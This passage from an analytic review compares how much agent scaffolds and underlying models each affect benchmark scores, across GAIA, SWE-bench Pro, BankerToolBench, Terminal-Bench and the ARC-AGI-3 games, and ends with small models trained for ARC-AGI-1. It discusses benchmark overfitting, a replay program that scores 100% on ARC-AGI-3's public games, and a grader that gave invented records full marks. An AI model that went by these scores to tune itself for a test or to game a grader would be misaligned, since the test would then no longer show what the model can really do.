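| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace registered a prediction in advance that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Anthropic models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the most capable of the three.

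The 28-point gap depends partly on how one counts the runs ended by the software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software could not read, which ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner, actor and rater. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when the model tried to fetch a web page, so the lost runs may have involved harder questions than average. The true gap therefore probably lies between the two figures.

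A bigger difficulty is that ReAct had to operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the planning with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Haiku, the weakest model, was thus the most sensitive to the scaffold when the tools were the same. The evidence that strong models remain sensitive to the scaffold comes mainly from the ReAct results.

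Extra computation is unlikely to explain these gains. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds, and wrote over 50% more text than either. When a tool failed partway through, the planning scaffolds still reached a correct answer 57% and 51% of the time, compared with 38% for ReAct.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. They collected published cases in which the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That is a 9.5-point difference, while the six leading models in the standard scaffold were 4.9 points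 apart. On a small version of another software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. Simplifying a scaffold can also help, as when the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

Different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, and striking cases are a poor guide to typical ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in each of three scaffolds of increasing quality on 100 software bugs. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

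The choice of models and scaffolds made a result like this likely. The researchers picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard, and their weakest scaffold never retried after an error, compressed a long context or checked an output. They limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable strength, so it does not cover a small model against a much stronger one. They also count six cases in which two models swapped places between scaffolds, but some of the score gaps are tiny. Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle scaffold was half a point, or one task in one of the two runs.

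### Studies that find small ones

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, many of which had marked correct solutions as wrong. They then ran three open models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
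| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single tool, the command line, and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two scaffolds add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The extra tools made almost no difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling did clearly worse in Pi. Across all attempts, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in success, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. The other 65% reflects how particular attempts at particular tasks turned out. The scaffold had more influence on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

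Scores this close to 100% leave a scaffold little to improve, but scaffolds also made little difference on a much harder test. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), Lau, Dücker and colleagues had investment bankers write 100 tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and about 150 marking criteria for each. An AI grader scored the models' work against those criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2% in three scaffolds, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5% and 56.7%. The time taken varied far more, with GPT-5.2 needing 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and 30 in OpenHands. Although the choice of scaffold hardly affected scores, adding an experienced banker's background knowledge to the instructions raised them significantly.

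The most quoted evidence against scaffolds comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times on problems from eight scientific fields, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown chemicals. In their summary, they attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the model and 1.5% to the scaffold.

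The 41.4% is the share attributed to an estimate of each model's reasoning ability in each field, which Ríos-García and colleagues derived from separate sets of questions. It is a share of only the variance that their statistical model explained, so it is not directly comparable with Dan and colleagues' shares of all variance. Ríos-García and colleagues also used two similar scaffolds, which both call the model, run the tool it selects, and return the result to it. Their models differed widely, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead tested similar models in very different scaffolds.

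In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the models the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On a routine machine-learning task, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. On tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the models improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Help in the context seems to replace ability much more easily in routine work than in work that involves forming and testing hypotheses.

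### Why the results differ

A further grid, from *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers five more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. One of the benchmarks is a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Applying the same formula to the average scores in each grid removes much of the apparent disagreement. The first column of figures gives the largest difference, in points, between scaffolds running the same model, and the second gives the largest difference between models in the same scaffold.

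| Test | Scaffold change | Model change | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, harder questions | 27.9 | 61.5 | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| The same without Haiku | 27.9 | 24.1 | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| 100 software bugs | 13.0 | 5.0 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| BankerToolBench | 2.2 | 3.8 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.0 | 54.0 | 88% | 2% | 10% |

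Chance variation between runs is mixed into all these shares, and rounding keeps some rows from adding to exactly 100%.

The model accounts for about three-quarters or more of the variance between average scores on both GAIA, with its 28-point scaffold effect, and SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance. The table gives 9% for the same SWE-Bench Pro V2 data because it uses the variance between average scores. Dan and colleagues use the variance between single attempts, most of which comes from task difficulty and chance. A share of variance also doesn't show how large an effect is. The scaffold's share in the table is 9% on both SWE-Bench Pro V2 and BankerToolBench, but its largest effect was 7.5 points on the first and 2.2 on the second.

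The model's apparent importance depends heavily on which models are tested. Removing Haiku, the weakest model, from the GAIA grid cuts the model's share from 75% to 24%. If the runs spoiled by the software fault count as failures, the share falls only from 89% to 75%. In a grid this small, the handling of one fault can decide which factor seems to dominate. Wang, Zhao and Ding also found that the range of models mattered when they tested five open models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. On questions about long patient histories, changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold across all five models, but the scaffold had the larger effect with only three of them.

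Averaging over their four kinds of task, Wang, Zhao and Ding attribute 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between the two and 18% to differences between runs. Their records also suggest that a bad scaffold does much more harm than an ordinary one because more of its runs end without an answer. On two kinds of task, they compared how often each scaffold's runs produced an answer, and how the scaffolds scored on questions that all of them had answered. In eight of the ten comparisons, scores on those shared questions differed by only 2 to 6 points, while the rate of answering differed by as much as 54 points. Switching between competent scaffolds therefore brings much less gain than replacing one that often fails to answer. This fits the small differences on BankerToolBench, where all three scaffolds were established general-purpose tools.

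The effect of each part of a scaffold depends on the task. Wang, Zhao and Ding built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time, including one that summarised older steps when a task's history grew too long. Without the summaries, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on long browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because its history overflowed the available space in nearly every run. Removing the summaries made no clear difference on clinical calculations, which are much shorter. By the same logic, a model that can answer a question directly should gain nothing from tools for browsing or remembering.

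On Terminal-Bench 4 the scaffold's average effect was close to zero, but that average conceals large effects in opposite directions:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.8% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
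| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. Li and colleagues traced some of these differences to small design choices. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, but GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own limits. OpenHands ends a run after the same action fails several times. Across the three benchmarks, that rule ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs because Kimi kept sending an edit without the text to insert. Li and colleagues scored one run per task, so chance accounts for some of the pattern, but *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark.

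With interactions this large, a scaffold that helps one small model may not help another. Whether weaker models generally depend more on the scaffold is unsettled. Li and colleagues cite *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on realistic office and software workflows, as evidence that they do. Starace's results support either answer, depending on whether one includes ReAct.

None of these grids isolates parameter count. A "model effect" covers everything that differs between two models, including their training data, their age and how much they were trained to use tools. In Wang, Zhao and Ding's browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0% and 26% across the five scaffolds, while Qwen3.6-35B, with less than a third as many parameters, scored between 32% and 47%. A large model effect is therefore evidence that the choice of model matters, but only indirect evidence that size does.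 To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to run models of different sizes with similar training, such as the Qwen3.5 family, in several scaffolds.

### When the scaffold makes the decisions

A grid can also mislead if the scaffold leaves the model almost nothing to do. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that this happened in their own benchmark. The system has to fetch every page of trade records from a simulated online service, retry when the service fails, remove the repeated records and summary rows it sometimes mixes in, and submit the rest. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

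The researchers then varied how many of the decisions belonged to the model:

- **Level 0:** the scaffold retries, fetches every page, cleans the records and submits them. The model only fills in blanks, such as which query to run.
- **Level 1:** the scaffold fetches the pages and writes the final file. After a fault, the model decides whether to retry or skip.
- **Level 2:** the model makes every decision, writes out the cleaned records and submits them.

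One experiment tested seven models at levels 0 and 2 on a version of the task with duplicate records. Each submission received a score from 0 to 1 based on how well it matched the true records, with penalties for missing and wrong records. At level 0, all seven models submitted identical files and scored 1. At level 2, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. Testing only at level 0 would have suggested that the choice of model makes no difference.

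Level 2 has a weakness too, because Llama's zeros partly reflect trouble with writing out a long list. On a wider set of these tasks, Llama often fetched most of the records but submitted an empty file. Level 1 should have separated such failures from bad decisions, but no model ever chose to skip in 120 runs, and all of them recovered about 83% of the records. The benchmark's original grader also checked the form of a submission instead of its contents, so it gave invented records the same score, 0.987, as the correct ones.

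Level 0 can still be the right choice for a buyer. If a fixed program handles every difficulty, the cheapest model will do, and in this case no model was needed. But the tie at level 0 isn't evidence that the models are equally able. In the GVS5H loop, three models of very different sizes scored within a point of each other, at 92% to 93%. These models wrote the plans and programs themselves, so their near-tie reflects their own work more than a tie at level 0 does, although scores this close to the maximum can also hide differences.

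## One model under several scaffolds on the ARC-AGI-3 games

In the grids compared above, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by at most 28 points. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small video games, changing the scaffold raised one model's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The second scaffold let the model keep more of its own history. Results like this led OpenAI and the benchmark's makers to argue publicly in 2026 about what a fair test should include.

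### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, made the games and describes them in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks were sets of static puzzles. An ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Players get no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. One game is a maze with turrets to disarm. In another, rewinding creates a "ghost" that repeats the player's earlier path and can hold a switch open. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

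Only moves in the game count towards the score, so thinking and running programs are free. For each level,

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of moves the model made and h is the number a good first-time human player needed (the upper median of those who finished the level). A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight: level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, a model that clears three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. One that finishes the whole game with 41% more moves than the human scores 50%.

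ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set and uses the fully private set for its annual competition. Anyone can study the public games, so interpreting a high score on them requires knowing how it was achieved. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that uses no model and scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves.

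The sets also differ in difficulty, but ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which is harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. It is therefore unsafe to subtract a score on one set from a score on the other.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol lost between moves

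At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, still a puzzlingly low score for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's scaffold, which made the model forget two things.

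After every move, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning, the working it writes before its visible answer. It kept only the move and any brief note beside it, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 boards fit within that limit. Human players need about 50 moves for the sixth level of VC33, one of the public games, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

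OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning carries the model's private reasoning over to the next turn. When a conversation grows too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, so the model keeps some account of the early moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

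The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens as before, so extra computation can't explain its higher score. In the GVS5H loop, which used far more computation, that alone might have explained the gain. OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the record five days earlier, but the comparison uses one model and one set of games.

Comparing that result with Anthropic's is less sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public set with the 30.2% on the semi-private set in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so the scores do not show which model was better.

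Lost memory may also account for some behaviour that looked like poor reasoning. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' explanations for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on the mirror explanation. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's difficulty condensing what it saw into a theory, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move might behave the same way.

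Other failures in those recordings have little to do with memory, and better memory might even have reinforced one of them. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The assumption happened to work on that level, but the model kept it on the next level and never recovered.

### Searching the past with code

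A summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes this problem in an early agent that kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 notes into 106. The agent had guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, but it listed the guess under "confirmed mechanics" and treated it as fact from then on.

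The scaffold in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves every move, the model's stated plan and the resulting board to a log file instead of summarizing them. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, far too many to read at once, so the model writes small programs to search it, for example for every move that changed the score or every time a certain object turned. The model is retrieving from its own past play, with the log as the datastore and its own code in place of a retriever.

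The log also lets the model test its theories. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules it had inferred, replayed its recorded moves in it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule where they differed. A theory written only as a sentence in the notes is harder to check this way.

Fox and colleagues compared their scaffold with the same coding agent without a log. That agent could still run code and keep notes. On the public games, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. With GPT-5.5, they also limited what the model could do with the log:

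| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score on the public set |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all tools, including writing files | 41.2% |

Keeping a log of the past helped little until the model could search it with code. The model's own notes mattered less. When Fox and colleagues erased the workspace after every call, the score fell by half a point for the agent with a log and by four points for the agent without one.

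The benefit depended on the game. Both agents did well when the current board showed most of what a player needed. But in a game where one set of controls moves two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. This pattern makes it more likely that the gain comes from access to the game's history.

The log also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Fox and colleagues let agents play five games in a row in the same dungeon. GPT-5.6's best result averaged 24.5% on a standard progress scale with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. These gains suggest that the scaffold does more than exploit features of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

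### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other developers built more elaborate scaffolds. Schema, which Fox and colleagues describe and rescore, has the model maintain a function that predicts the next board. The model tests this function against past moves and uses it to search for a winning sequence. Schema reached 99.0% on the public set.

| Scaffold | Model | Moves allowed per game | Score on the public set |
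|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 41.2% (average of five runs) |
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 60.1% (best of five) |
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 500 | 82.1% (best of two) |
| Schema | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 500 | 84.4% (best of two) |
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 2,000 | 97.4% (best of two) |
| Schema | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | up to 3,000 | 99.0% (best of two) |

"Best of five" keeps the highest of five scores for each game, which adds 18.9 points for GPT-5.5, slightly more than the log adds. Allowing more moves adds about 15 points for both scaffolds in the table. Schema and PRO-LONG differ by only about two points under either limit, although Schema has twelve special tools and PRO-LONG has a prompt of about 30 lines. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting a strong model write and test code against its history. Schema's retained runs alone cost $6,447, against $1,750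 for PRO-LONG with Fable 5 at 2,000 moves.

In August, NVIDIA researchers reported a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold called AVO, which manages the model's memory and adds a supervisor. One of the summaries in SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model, is now* (2026) compares this with a 30% baseline for "the raw model" and concludes that scaffolding matters far more than a newer model. That baseline matches ARC Prize's score for Opus 5 on the semi-private games. ARC Prize does not give those games to outside developers, so the 100% almost certainly comes from the public games, and the 70-point gain compares scores on two different sets of games.

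Wu and colleagues' results also count against the conclusion. They ran several models in the PRO-LONG loop on the public games. Opus 4.7 scored 46.8%, while Opus 5 scored between 96.9% and 99.95% in three runs. Prompts and some other conditions varied, but it is hard to attribute a 50-point difference to them. The newer model roughly doubled the score even though the older one also had a good scaffold.

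### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

In September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison of two scaffolds on the semi-private games, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Using these games removes the concern that somebody had designed a scaffold specifically for them. The standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models and carries forward notes that the model selects. The provider adapter uses the developer's own context-management tools, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Neither scaffold lets the model run code.

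| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The usual headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score in each column, and those scores come from different effort levels. The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort, and 80 at low effort. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

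In the top row of the table, reasoning effort is set to none, so there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to retain, yet it still adds more than 61 points. Most of that gain probably comes from a better record of the game itself. The standard scaffold also does better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard scaffold keeps.

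Later models have scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 20, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%. It gives each model a single score without naming the scaffold, although ARC Prize's policy is to label scaffolds. GPT-6's 99.95% matches Astra's result with the adapter, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came with an adapter. Differences of two or three points between such scores are weak evidence of which model is better at unfamiliar games.

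### Why July and September scores are hard to compare

During the year, ARC Prize rewrote its test prompt to explicitly invite models to write notes. The original prompt told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (June 1, 2026), GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the name of a move, which left them with no notes to carry over. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

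Spending limits also changed in practice. The testing policy caps a run at $10,000. Opus 4.8's run slightly exceeded that in June, and ARC Prize announced a firm limit for each game. Astra's standard runs in September cost between $26,000 and $50,000. A run that reaches its spending limit partway through a game misses the later levels, which carry the most weight, so Astra may have had an advantage over models tested earlier.

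The handling of memory may have changed too. In July, OpenAI described a scaffold that dropped the oldest messages. In September, ARC Prize described one that keeps a model's chosen notes throughout the game. Both descriptions could be of the same software, or the software could have improved. The scoring rule has changed at least once. Fox and colleagues found that a published score of 36.1% for Arcgentica, another scaffold, became 39.0% under the current rule.

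TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores come from the semi-private set, but Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold, Astra scores 62.7%, 55 points above Sol, though some of that gap may reflect Astra's larger budget or better notes. Moving Astra from the standard scaffold to the adapter at the same effort adds another 36 points.

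### What a fair scaffold would include

ARC Prize wants the score to reflect the model's ability to learn something new, and warns in its technical report of two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when somebody who knows the public games builds or trains a system and then tests it on those games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when somebody prepares a system for this type of game, for example by training it on thousands of imitations or writing useful strategies into the scaffold. Either can raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

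The report supports this with an experiment in which ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds, showed them only three public games, and then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. Results varied widely. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% in a scaffold from Duke University, an earlier project by Fox and colleagues. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold. ARC Prize concludes that a scaffold's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

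This example does not fit the conclusion very well, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had seen. The scaffold succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The failure may also have come from the model. When Wu and colleagues ran Opus 5 in the later PRO-LONG loop, its best run cleared every level of every public game, including BP35. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to judge a scaffold by a few successful games.

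OpenAI replies that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that a scaffold that discards memory measures a product nobody uses. The company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way. The June prompt change supports this point. Before the change, the same instructions left some developers' models with useful notes and others with none, so an identical scaffold did not treat all models equally.

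François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he would rule out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allow general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers makes comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, though it still holds that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard scaffold.

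By Chollet's rule, retained reasoning and compaction are clearly legitimate, because they contain no information about the games. They also bring the test closer to the one people took, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. PRO-LONG is harder to judge. Its prompt contains no game rules and it works on NetHack, but Fox and colleagues developed it on public ARC-AGI-3 games and reported scores on that set. It also lets the model write and run programs, which the human testers could not do. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, and treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

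The line between model and scaffold is also likely to keep moving. The technical report predicts that the best general ideas from outside scaffolds will end up inside the developers' own services. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Techniques once excluded from a standard test as outside help would then be counted as part of the model.

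### Whether small models gain as much

If the scaffold supplies the missing intelligence, it should help weak models too, but if it only lets a model keep and use what it has worked out, it should help little when the model rarely works out the rules. The best available evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who also ran Qwen3.8-27B in the PRO-LONG loop on the public games.

| Model in the PRO-LONG loop | Runs | Score on the public set | Levels cleared (of 183) |
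|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 96.9% to 99.95% | 179 to 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46.8% | 116 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 6.8% to 8.4% | 34 to 42 |

In the GVS5H loop, this Qwen model had matched Fable 5 on programming problems. On the public games, however, Fable 5 averaged 94.6% in PRO-LONG with 2,000 moves allowed, more than eleven times Qwen's best score. Qwen did not come close to Fable 5's score even with a scaffold that stores the past perfectly and lets the model search it with code.

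Qwen wrote 1,274 scripts in one run, more than in any of the Claude runs, and cleared 42 levels, so a lack of activity does not explain its failures. Opus 5 was better at carrying its work forward. In one game, it kept five functions that described the rules and replaced four that described the old level's layout. Qwen never imported or copied a script from an earlier level, but neither did Opus 4.7, which cleared nearly three times as many levels. The lack of script reuse can therefore explain only part of the gap.

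Wu and colleagues warn against ranking their runs, because prompts, limits and operating modes differed. They did not run Qwen without the loop, and ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. But Qwen scored 8.4% with the loop, so it gained at most 8.4 points, while the log alone added at least 15.7 points for each of the three stronger models that Fox and colleagues tested. Qwen's relative gain could still be very large if it would have scored close to zero without the loop. Measured in points, the results favour the view that better memory mainly helps models that can already work out how a game works.

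A more direct test would run a weak model on the semi-private set twice, once with the standard scaffold and once with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's results table lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%, but not which scaffold each used. If both used adapters, their scores would be strong evidence that adapters do little for weak models.

A system can do well in the annual competition without a leading commercial model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. The competition uses the fully private games, so the winners cannot have tuned their system to them, but they did build it for this type of game. Extra software did not always help. One prize-winning entry from an earlier round, based on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, had its best run with all the extra software switched off. Its author told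 ARC Prize that results on the public games were a poor guide to the competition score.

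## Small models trained for one benchmark or one kind of task

Training a small model for a particular test, which unlike a scaffold changes the model's parameters, can also help it beat larger ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes such training as one of two main ways to get high scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. The other is to run a leading model with a lot of test-time compute.

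### The puzzles and how a model trains on them

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) are the static predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second, with every cell correct. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles use the same rule. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. Most people can solve most of them, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

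In test-time training, the system adjusts the model's parameters using the worked examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes a typical sequence:

1. The system starts from a model already trained on other grid puzzles.
2. It takes the new puzzle's worked examples and makes variants of them by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. Three examples in eight orientations and ten colourings give 240 pairs.
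3. It trains the model to produce the second grid of each pair from the first. Many systems use LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.
4. The model predicts an answer for many variants of the test grid.
5. The system undoes each rotation or recolouring, counts the answers as votes, and submits the two most common.
6. It restores the original parameters before the next puzzle.

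*ARC-AGI and Small Models* describes an experiment by Akyürek and colleagues in which a model solved 5 puzzles without test-time training and 29 with it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the gain from test-time training disappeared when the researchers put wrong answers in the worked examples, which suggests that the model learns the actual rule.

### Tiny models and the language models they outscored

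The Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, a thousandth as many as Qwen3.8-27B, and it scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. HRM beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, according to IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?*. IBM also lists OpenAI's o3, but apparently means the smaller o3-mini, which Kellogg (2025) names in *Bluesky Thread*.

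Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) scored about 45%, outscoring the same language models. TRM is a single network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters, and trains on one puzzle at a time with no earlier training.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% to 34% | 4% |
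| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| HRM, public puzzles | 27 million | 41% | – |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |

The usual parameter counts for HRM and TRM are too low because they leave out the separate list of trained numbers that each model stores for every variant of every puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde points out that these lists add more than 100 million parameters to TRM, and calls the usual figure of 7 million misleading. Even with these lists included, TRM is far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

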